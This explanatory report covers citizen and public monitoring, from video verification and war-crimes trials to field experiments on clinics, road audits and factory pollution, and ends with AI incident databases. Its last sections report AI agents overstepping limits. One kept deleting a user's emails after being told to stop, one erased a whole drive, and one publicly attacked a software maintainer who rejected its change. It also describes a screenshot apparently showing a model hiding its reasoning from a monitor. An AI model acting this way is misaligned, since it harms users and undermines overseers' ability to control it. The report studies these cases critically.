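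Investigators locate the scene by listing its fixed features, such as a water tower, a bend in the road or a row of pylons, and looking for the same arrangement in satellite images and street photographs. Several features that line up from a single camera position are much harder to explain by chance than one matching feature, since many towns have a water tower.

To date a video, investigators usually start with the upload, which sets the latest possible time. Finding an older copy exposes a recycled clip. Shadows help with the time of day. If a vertical pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's angle above the horizon is arctan(*h*/*s*), so a three-metre pole with a three-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. The sun passes that height at most twice a day, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the shadow's direction shows which it is. Shadows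 are less useful for the date, because the sun takes almost the same path on two days of the year. For that, investigators turn to weather records, crops or half-finished buildings.

Investigators next look for corroboration from independent sources. Reposts of the same clip don't count, but a second video of the same column of smoke, filmed by a stranger on another street, does. Investigators can also plot the two lines of sight on a map, and the point where they cross can show where the smoke began. A chatbot screenshot has no streets or shadows to check, so a faked AI transcript can be harder to expose than a faked video.

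Finally, investigators keep a record of custody, which lists everyone who has handled the file and what they did to it. A prosecutor will probably need this record, even if a newspaper never does, because a defence lawyer can ask how the court knows that nobody altered the video after investigators downloaded it.

### When the crowd names the wrong person

A crowd can locate a building fairly safely, because buildings don't move and anyone can check the answer, but naming a person from a blurry picture is far more dangerous.

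After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit searched photographs of the spectators for the bombers. When the FBI released pictures of two suspects, some users thought one resembled Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing since March. His name spread across Twitter overnight, helped by a false claim that police had mentioned it over the radio.

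The bombers were two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, and the FBI identified Tamerlan from his fingerprints. Tripathi's family had set up a Facebook page to help find him, but took it down after strangers filled it with abuse. People from Brown's rowing team spotted his body in the water a few days later. Reddit apologised to the family.

Thousands of people had repeated the name without independent evidence, and the repetition made a guess based on a resemblance look corroborated. Unlike the crowd, the police could compare fingerprints, and a mistake in a private police file would at least not have led strangers to insult the family.

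### What a court asks of online evidence

Courts decide whether to consider a video at all (its admissibility) and how far to believe it (its weight). The International Criminal Court and many courts in continental Europe admit most relevant material, and disputes there are mainly about weight. English and American criminal courts exclude more material before a jury sees it.

The United Nations human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations in 2020 to give investigators common standards before their evidence reaches any of these courts. It describes an investigation as a cycle of searching, assessing, collecting, preserving, verifying and analysing. Under the protocol, investigators should also stay objective, collect no more personal data than they need and consider the safety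 of the people who filmed or appear in the material. An amateur who follows it will be better able to answer a judge's questions, but no court has to accept evidence because it was gathered this way.

Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group founded in 2014, and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), an organisation of human rights lawyers, developed a method for collecting online evidence intended to meet the stricter standard of admissibility in court. They tested it in a mock hearing under English law, using footage of an airstrike in Yemen. The hearing set no precedent, but it let lawyers challenge the method before a real case depended on it.

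Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two organisations have used the method to investigate attacks there, keeping the legal work separate from Bellingcat's journalism. The separation makes sense because journalists choose the strongest material and want to publish soon, while an investigator who may testify has to explain the whole search, including anything that helps the accused. Publishing early can also influence what witnesses say they remember.

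### Two cases that reached a verdict

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Local people had photographed and filmed a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile launcher, travelling through territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Bellingcat and other volunteers located the scenes in these images and reconstructed the launcher's route. They compared the launcher's dents, markings and other details with videos of a Russian military convoy posted weeks earlier, and traced it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In 2018, an official Dutch-led investigation team reached the same conclusion after making its own comparison.

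In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of bringing down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed to the use of the missile. Neither side appealed.

Open sources were mainly useful for tracing the launcher. Photographs and videos helped the court establish its route, and other images supported the finding that the missile came from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. But such images can't show who asked for the launcher or told its crew where to go. To establish that, the court relied heavily on telephone calls intercepted by Ukraine's security service and data on which phone masts the callers had used. Investigators also recovered metal fragments from the wreckage and the victims' bodies, took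 statements from witnesses whose identities they protected, and commissioned expert tests of the missile.

Most of the case against the three men therefore depended on state powers. Without the open sources, the court would have had less evidence to check the calls against, and Russia's denials would have met less resistance in the years before the trial. Even with both kinds of evidence, the court did not establish who fired the missile, and in 2023 the investigators suspended their search for the crew and for those higher up.

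The second case concerns Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian rebel who took part in shooting seven captured government soldiers in 2012. The following year, the *New York Times* published a video of the killings that it had obtained from a former rebel. By then Sakhanh had moved to Sweden, where police arrested him in 2016.

Sakhanh admitted that he had fired, but said he was carrying out a death sentence from a rebel court. The dispute was therefore about how long the rebels had held the prisoners. Other online videos helped to date the capture, and the Swedish judges concluded that the rebels had killed the prisoners within about two days of it, too soon for a fair trial. The court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison in 2017, and an appeal court upheld the sentence that year.

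Public video contributed much more in this case. It recorded the crime itself and helped to defeat the defence. The Swedish state arrested, questioned and imprisoned Sakhanh, which it could do because he was living in Sweden. The Dutch court had to try the MH17 defendants in their absence, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

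## What happens when citizens monitor public services and companies?

It is hard to say how much the videos of the Minneapolis shootings changed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Public monitoring of clinics, road projects and factories is easier to study because researchers can run randomised trials, as they did with body cameras. The results so far range from a large fall in child deaths to no effect.

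### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

In 2004, the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began a trial at 50 rural clinics in Uganda, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day and patients waited more than two hours on average. They randomly chose half of the clinics for community monitoring. Villagers near those clinics received a report card on the staff's performance, then met the health workers and agreed on a plan for improvement. After a year, the death rate among children under five was 26 percent lower than around the other clinics, and the infant death rate was 32 percent lower, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017). VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* (2019) puts the reduction in under-five deaths at 33 percent.

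More than four years after the trial began, and with very little follow-up, under-five deaths were still 23 percent lower and infant deaths 28 percent lower.

The performance data came from professional surveys, not from the villagers. Such surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version at 25 more clinics. Villagers and staff at 13 of these held the same kind of meetings, but without report cards. These meetings had little effect on how staff behaved or on anyone's health.

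The improvement plans suggest why. Villagers and staff without data mostly asked for outside help, such as more money and supplies from the authorities or charities, while those with data concentrated on absent staff, opening hours, waiting times and how staff dealt with patients, all of which the clinic could fix itself. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues conclude that the report cards helped villagers tell poor work from poor funding. The cheaper trial was small and could easily have missed a moderate fall in child deaths. Still, for several outcomes, including infant deaths and use of the clinics, its results differed from the first trial's by more than chance would likely explain.

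Ten years after the first trial, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tried to repeat it on a much larger scale, at 376 health centres in 16 districts (*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, 2026). Half of the centres received only part of the programme, so the main comparison covers the 187 that received either all of it or none, along with 7,288 nearby households.

The full programme followed the original closely. Villagers and staff received report cards comparing their health centre with the district average, with drawings by local artists for people who could not read. Village meetings drew about 100 people on average, and staff met separately. The two groups then met and signed a joint agreement, and organisers returned every six months to check progress. The people who collected the results did not know which centres were in the programme.

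After 20 months, care was slightly better. The share of patients who said that someone had clearly explained their diagnosis rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the share who had privacy during their examination rose by 1.5 points. Health centres were also 5.9 points less likely to have run out of key medicines. Less theft may explain this, since 88 percent of households cited health workers selling medicines on the side as an important reason for poor service, but staff may also have ordered supplies on time. Overall, the quality of treatment rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. Researchers usually consider effects below 0.2 small.

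Child deaths did not fall, other measures of health did not improve, and people did not use the health centres more. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on these outcomes.

The programme was also meant to make villagers put more pressure on staff, but it did not. Two of the seven measures of monitoring and pressure got worse, and the other five did not change. For example, villagers in the programme were less likely to think that the community would find out if a health worker was not making an effort.

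Raffler and colleagues therefore think the programme influenced staff directly. Some of that influence may have come from local government health officials, who, unlike the villagers, can punish health workers. The effect on the quality of treatment was nearly twice as large where these officials attended the meetings. But the officials chose whether to attend, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

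### Why the second trial found so little

Raffler and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to Uganda's progress between the two trials. Deaths before the age of five fell from 117 per 1,000 children born in 2004 to 59 in 2014. They also compared six similar trials and found that the programmes tended to achieve more where children's health was worse to begin with.

| Trial and starting year | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births | Did citizens apply more pressure? | Did more people use clinics? |
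|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

Child deaths fell in both places where more than 100 in every 1,000 children were dying. In Sierra Leone they fell without any increase in citizen pressure, so the programme may have worked there by getting sick children to a clinic. That saves more lives where families rarely go to one than where most already do. The 2014 trial fits this pattern, because child deaths did fall in the areas where the first survey had recorded any.

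This account of the health results is plausible, though six trials that differ in many other ways can't establish it. It explains less well why villagers pushed harder in 2004 but not in 2014. Raffler and colleagues suggest that villagers had no way to punish staff, couldn't tell laziness from a lack of supplies, and may have feared that complaining would look like opposition to the government. But Uganda had the same president in 2004, and the local committees meant to oversee clinics couldn't punish staff then either.

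The first trial may also have overstated the benefits because it included only 50 clinics. With so few, chance differences between the two groups can make a programme look better than it is. The follow-up four years later can't rule this out, because it covered the same villages. The larger trial is the better guide for anyone planning such a programme today, since conditions in most African countries are now closer to Uganda's in 2014 than to Uganda's in 2004.

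### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared official and public monitoring in an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers.

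To measure theft, Olken needed to know what each road had really cost. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the amount the village had reported:

missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

A village that reported $10,000 for a road that cost $7,900 would score about 0.24, or 24 percent, which was the average score. Because some material is always lost during construction, Olken also built test roads without any theft and adjusted the measure so that those roads scored zero.

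Normally, a village had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them before construction began that auditors would definitely come. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points.

Even when an audit was certain, almost 20 percent of the money was missing. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom found proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials who were caught often had to return the money publicly, and the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Shame may therefore explain part of the audits' effect. Olken's experiment can't separate the effect of shame from that of the audit itself, because every audited village also had the public meeting. Officials may also have found another way to profit, since their relatives got more of the jobs on audited projects.

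Villagers already had a formal say, because the programme paid out the money in three instalments and the building team had to explain its spending at an open meeting before receiving the second and third. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, most of them from the village elite. Olken had hundreds of invitations handed out in some villages, and in others added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell only slightly on average, and that fall could easily be due to chance.

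Two results differed from the average. Invitations substantially reduced missing wages, but not missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Workers know whether they were paid and lose money if they keep quiet, whereas everyone loses only a little when the gravel is too thin, so each villager would rather somebody else confronted the officials. The comment forms also reduced missing spending in villages where schools handed them out. Where village officials were involved, they could give the forms to their own supporters.

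### Did the audits crowd out the villagers?

Olken had assigned audits and invitations independently, so some villages got both, some got one and some got neither. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used this to ask whether villagers achieved more when no auditor was coming. They combined the villages that received invitations alone with those that also received comment forms. The average shares of missing spending were:

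| | No invitations | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 4% chance of an audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

In villages without a certain audit, invitations sent through schools cut missing spending by about as much as an audit did. In villages with one, they made no detectable difference. Gonzalez and colleagues call this crowding out, meaning that villagers made less effort because auditors seemed to have the matter in hand. In their model, a villager takes part if

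*λ* + (*φ*<sub>1</sub> − *φ*<sub>0</sub>)*ξ* ≥ *c*

Here *c* is the cost of taking part, *λ* is the satisfaction of having done so, and *ξ* is what an honestly built road is worth to the villager. The chance that officials are stopped from stealing is *φ*<sub>1</sub> if the villager takes part and *φ*<sub>0</sub> if not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road built honestly is worth $20 to a villager, and that attending the meeting costs $1 in lost time and brings no satisfaction in itself. Without an audit, the villager expects that attending will raise the chance of an honestly built road from 30 to 40 percent. That increase is worth $2, so it makes sense to go. If an audit has already raised the chance to 80 percent and attending would add only two percentage points, going is worth 40 cents, less than the lost time, so the villager stays home.

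Records of the meetings give the idea some support. In villages that were not certain to be audited, invitations led villagers to raise more problems and made the meeting more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier. Invitations had neither effect in villages that were certain to be audited. But they increased attendance by ordinary villagers in both groups, by about 13 people per meeting where an audit was not certain and 10.5 where it was, a difference that could be due to chance. They also increased talk of corruption by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

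The evidence for crowding out is suggestive at best. It depends on the villages where schools delivered the invitations. Focusing on these villages makes sense because neighbourhood heads, who delivered the invitations elsewhere, could choose whom to invite, but it leaves fewer villages to compare. The estimated effects with and without an audit differ by 10.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.3, so the 95 percent range runs from about −2 to 23 points and includes zero. In two other versions of the analysis, the difference shrinks to 7.0 and 8.4 points and is not statistically significant even by a looser standard. Gonzalez and colleagues were also looking for a pattern in an experiment that someone else had designed for another purpose, which makes a chance finding more likely.

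Even if the gap is real, villagers may not have lost interest. The audits may have stopped the thefts that villagers could notice, leaving only those too well hidden for either group. The experiment also can't show whether public participation makes auditors less effective, because the auditors followed the same procedure everywhere.

Audited villages still lost the smallest share of the money, between 18 and 20 percent whether or not they received invitations, but the best unaudited villages lost only slightly more. The reanalysis suggests that villagers can partly make up for a missing audit if the people they monitor don't control who is invited. Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that inviting villagers would be almost three times as cost-effective as auditing, but they assume that the two work equally well and that sending invitations is free. One experiment on village roads is also too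 little evidence to predict whether audits of AI developers would discourage outside monitors.

### Public complaints about Chinese factories

People who live near a polluting factory usually can't withhold its money or dismiss its manager, but they can complain to a regulator. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether complaining publicly makes a difference.

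China was an unusually good place to study citizen monitoring. The government requires major polluters to run automatic sensors on their chimneys and waste pipes, and since 2013 local regulators have had to publish the hourly readings as they come in. The system covers 24,620 plants, which produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. More than a third of the plants broke a pollution limit in 2019, even though regulators could see every reading. A regulator who receives a complaint based on these readings therefore learns nothing new about the pollution, only that someone objects to it.

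The experiment ran from May to December 2020. Each day, a computer program picked out plants that seemed to have broken a limit in the previous 24 hours. Graduate students then checked the readings by hand, since sensors can give false alarms when a plant shuts down. Fewer than half of the 12,596 apparent violations were real, so posting the unchecked list would have wrongly accused hundreds of companies.

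The researchers had randomly divided the plants into three groups. If a plant in the largest group broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately, by contacting the regulator or phoning the company. For plants in a smaller group, the volunteer posted essentially the same complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the local environmental regulator. Nobody complained about the plants in the control group.

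Plants in the control group broke a pollution limit on 0.94 percent of days. Public complaints reduced that rate by about 62 percent and private ones by about 24 percent. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and the average reading on a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. It made no detectable difference whether volunteers complained privately to the regulator or to the company.

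To test whether visibility was the reason, Buntaine and colleagues paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts averaged less than one. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the other posts, and the added likes and shares raised the reply rate by about six percentage points. They also made regulators over 60 percent more likely to show that they had inspected the plant.

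Conversations with regulators suggest why so little attention had such an effect. Local politicians want economic growth and often tell regulators unofficially not to get in the way of important companies. But both politicians and regulators know that a protest over pollution could end the politicians' careers. A public complaint that other people are sharing might lead to a protest, which a private complaint is unlikely to do. In line with this, regulators who were closer to a possible promotion tolerated more pollution before the experiment and responded more to public complaints during it. Threatening to tell a newspaper or a higher level of government made no clear difference.

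If a regulator responds to public attention, anyone who can create that attention can influence the regulator. The likes in this experiment came from accounts run by a marketing company, and they still led regulators to inspect factories. The researchers had checked that the complaints were true, but a company could use the same method to send inspectors to a competitor.

The researchers also tested whether complaints shifted pollution between plants without reducing it, which could happen if regulators neglected some plants to deal with the ones receiving complaints. They made 95 percent of plants eligible for complaints in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants that received no complaints did not break the limits more often in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air of those cities was about 3.5 percent lower, although that estimate is imprecise.

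Two features of the Chinese setting probably made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. First, almost all of the big polluters that the researchers visited with inspectors already owned the equipment needed to meet the limits, and sometimes switched it off to save energy, so they could comply within hours once somebody insisted. Second, the government had invited citizens to complain through these channels, and the regulators who received the complaints could order inspections and fines. China already had nearly complete observation but weak enforcement, which the public complaints strengthened.

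### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Publicity can also affect companies that nobody has named. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines about employers it had fined heavily. After a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

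OSHA's own inspectors, not the public, found the violations, and OSHA published them. The study therefore shows what publicity can add to a formal audit, but not whether outsiders could have found the same problems.

According to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), OSHA issued a press release when a fine exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers fined just above the threshold were probably much like those fined just below it, except that they were more likely to appear in the newspaper. The paper could therefore compare what happened at workplaces near employers in each group.

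The figure of 73 percent is less certain than it sounds. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. In the appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces near an employer just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near an employer just below it. To estimate the effect of an actual press release, Johnson divided 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73 percent of the average of 2.3. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the error. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.4 fewer violations to 2.9, which is more than the average itself. Publicity very probably helped, but the true effect could be much smaller than 73 percent, and so could the number of inspections needed to match it.

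Employers seem to have feared their workers more than the general public. After a press release, workplaces within ten kilometres had about 1.8 fewer violations where unions were strong, but there was no change where unions were weak. Johnson (2017) reasons in *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation* that workers with more bargaining power can use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Places with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so unions may not fully explain the difference.

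Customers can also punish companies for violations. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings maker a week after OSHA publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers also told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

Much of the effect probably came through local newspapers. The effect was larger where the main newspaper was small, and small newspapers were more likely to report on a press release. As the American Economic Association points out, both unions and local newspapers have been declining, so the same policy might achieve less today.

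### What the successes have in common

The public was much better at using reliable evidence than at producing it. In almost every case where monitoring worked, someone with special access had collected the evidence. Surveyors compiled the Ugandan report cards, sensors inside the plants measured China's pollution, and inspectors found the violations that OSHA publicised. The main exception is the Indonesian workers, who knew from their own pay that money was missing.

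Good evidence was not enough, though, since the second Ugandan trial also supplied report cards. Monitoring worked better when the people being monitored could fix the problem themselves. A factory can switch its filters back on and a nurse can come to work on time, but neither villagers nor nurses can make the health ministry send more medicine. If staff can plausibly blame somebody else for a failure, villagers have little reason to press them about it.

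When monitoring succeeded, the findings also usually reached someone who could impose consequences and had a reason to do so. Chinese regulators could already punish polluters, but many did so only when ignoring a violation threatened their careers. American unions had a direct interest in safer workplaces. This is close to Fox's combination of voice and teeth, but adds that those with the power to act also need a motive. Formal power alone did little in Indonesia, where the local elite dominated the village meetings that could hold up the next instalment.

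Villagers in the first Ugandan trial had no formal power over health workers, yet they seem to have changed how the clinics worked. If that result is right, disapproval from neighbours may have been punishment enough for staff who had to face them every day. The managers of a large company rarely meet the people their decisions affect, so monitors of companies are more likely to need the support of a regulator, a union or a major customer.

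## What can the public see of AI systems in use?

Outsiders rely on news stories and on what users choose to post about AI systems, because nobody publishes data comparable to the hourly emissions figures that Chinese regulators can read from the country's major polluters. Public incident databases collect the news stories. Since late 2025, a British project called the Loss of Control Observatory has collected posts in which users show an AI system misleading them or ignoring their instructions. These sources have produced thousands of cases, but outsiders can't use them to determine how often AI systems go wrong or whether the systems are getting safer.

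### How incident databases collect events

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what becomes an entry. Each entry covers one incident and links to the reports behind it, most of them news articles. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,200 by October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697.

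The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* requires an incident to be a specific event whose harm goes beyond "ordinary friction" and would not have happened without AI. Editors must not count a lawsuit or a follow-up article as a new event, and they word titles cautiously, which is why so many contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". AI lacks the clear definitions of an incident that aviation has, so the database adds to its rules as new kinds of case arrive, and what counts can change from one year to the next.

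The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a larger and almost fully automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event's label changes if most of its articles get a different one. Another model writes the summary and looks for earlier entries about the same event.

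By the end of October 2026, the OECD had listed about 18,700 AI incidents and hazards, based on news stories it does not verify. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

Totals from either source combine very different events. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one entry for scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a couple for vet's fees. When a news outlet covered the Observatory's count of more than 300 cases for July 2026, the OECD monitor logged the story as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The machine-written explanation cited "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although the Observatory had stressed that most of its cases caused no significant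 harm.

### What the news leaves out

A harm usually reaches either database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and tells a reporter who thinks it worth a story. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the databases most easily capture sudden, dramatic harms reported in English and tend to miss chronic and diffuse ones.

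Public databases of AI incidents can miss harm to children that develops gradually. A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide is a distinct event that journalists can report, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. None of the records contained a child's own account; they all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

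Well-known companies attract more coverage too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had told investors. It linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have a huge number of users and are constantly in the news, so the ranking isn't evidence that they are unusually careless.

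Editors' choices also affect which incidents the public sees. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country of under two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the lead editor explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search through older local coverage. The cluster reflects that search, not unusually high AI misuse in Kosovo. Other countries may have just as many cases in newspapers that nobody has searched.

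Even trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. Growing interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the database misses a growing share of incidents.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

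The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute to find cases that the news misses. It mainly looks for scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as covertly pursuing goals that the system's users or developers do not share. The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be misaligned or covert, such as when a coding agent openly ignores an instruction not to delete files.

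The evidence comes from transcripts, mostly screenshots, that people post on X. The researchers chose X because many people who use AI at work post there and users had reported earlier cases there first. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, the search found 3,391,950 posts.

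A cheap language model then screened the posts. It was instructed to keep borderline posts, because a later stage could reject false alarms but not recover missed cases. It removed 94.6 percent of the posts and left 183,420.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Posts with no evidence beyond the user's word scored at most 2. A score of 3 or 4 meant there was some evidence, but an ordinary explanation remained plausible. The researchers treated the 895 posts that scored 5 or more as credible.

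Several people often post about the same event, so the researchers removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups whose descriptions were similar enough if they involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. Removing duplicates left 698 distinct incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

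| Score | Evidence required | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
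| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the minimum score the researchers chose. They would have counted 182 incidents with a minimum of 6, and only 30 with a minimum of 7.

In the one incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no explicit request for such a post. Few of the other incidents have this much independent support.

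Searching beyond the news turned up cases that the databases lacked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. Such searches can also find cases sooner. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, reportedly kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop. The Observatory's data, which end on March 12, appear to include this case, but the AI Incident Database did not add it until at least May.

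### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, two experts independently applied the nine-point scale to 52 posts. The researchers measured how well they agreed with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the gap between two scores, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The experts' agreement was 0.70, which is conventionally called substantial. The researchers combined the experts' scores into a consensus and compared nine language models with it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus most closely, at 0.77, and gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task.

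That is a respectable result for a difficult judgement. On the same measure, two experts who rated the severity of harms in ten AI Incident Database entries reached only 0.31, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*. But Claude's result does not show that it judges posts better than an expert. An average of two people's scores is usually less erratic than either person's, which makes it easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of the nine models, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs.

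The bigger problem is that the test can't show how many of the 698 incidents are false alarms. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, whereas in the real data only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. When genuine cases are that rare, even a tiny error rate can mean that many of the accepted posts are false alarms. Suppose 500 of the 183,420 posts were genuine and the model accepted all of them, but also wrongly accepted two in every thousand of the others. That would add about 366 false alarms, and 42 percent of the accepted posts would be wrong. At that error rate, a test on 52 posts would probably contain no false alarms.

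Experts could settle the matter by checking a random sample of the accepted posts. The researchers read many incidents themselves, but concentrated on those with high scores or behaviours of particular interest.

### Fakes, exaggeration and ordinary errors

Both the experts and the models judged each post by its contents alone, so they could agree perfectly about a forgery. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways in which a post could mislead them, and their instructions to the scoring model address each one:

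- **The transcript could be fake.** The model rejects jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts, where fakes are more likely, and considers whether the evidence is plausible.
- **The user could exaggerate or leave out context.** The model marks a post down if the context is unclear or the user's own prompt may have caused the behaviour.
- **The behaviour could be an ordinary error.** When in doubt, the model has to assume that it is.
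- **The transcript could come from an experiment.** The model labels such posts, and the researchers exclude them.

These rules should remove clumsy fakes and obvious jokes, but a careful forger could still get past them because they all depend on a language model reading the post. The researchers sometimes looked into an incident's background, but they did not routinely contact the person who posted it. They say they could not verify the transcript in one of their most striking finds, a screenshot that seems to show Claude hiding its reasoning from a second model that summarises it.

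Shared links are much harder to fake than screenshots because they open a copy of the conversation on the developer's website, where the user can't edit the text. However, the copy may not show instructions that the user set up beforehand, and the developer controls the site where the evidence is stored. Links also exist mainly for chatbot conversations. When an agent deletes files on somebody's computer, the only evidence is usually a screenshot and whatever traces other people can find. The matplotlib case is so well documented partly because those traces were public.

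Exaggeration is probably more common than forgery, and sometimes the AI system contributes to it. In several incidents, part of the evidence is that the system admitted to deception when the user confronted it. One agent, for example, conceded that a "control bias" had influenced its technical advice. But a language model may produce a confession simply because the user accused it, so an admission is weak evidence of what caused the original behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. A log of what the agent did, such as deleting files, is better evidence than its admissions or its written reasoning.

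Ordinary error is the hardest explanation to rule out. One user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased the whole drive, including years of photographs and client work. The tool may have misunderstood the request, and most of the serious harms in the Observatory's data could be explained the same way. That uncertainty matters a great deal to researchers who study scheming, but it matters less for accountability, because the user lost the photographs either way and could reasonably demand an explanation from Google.

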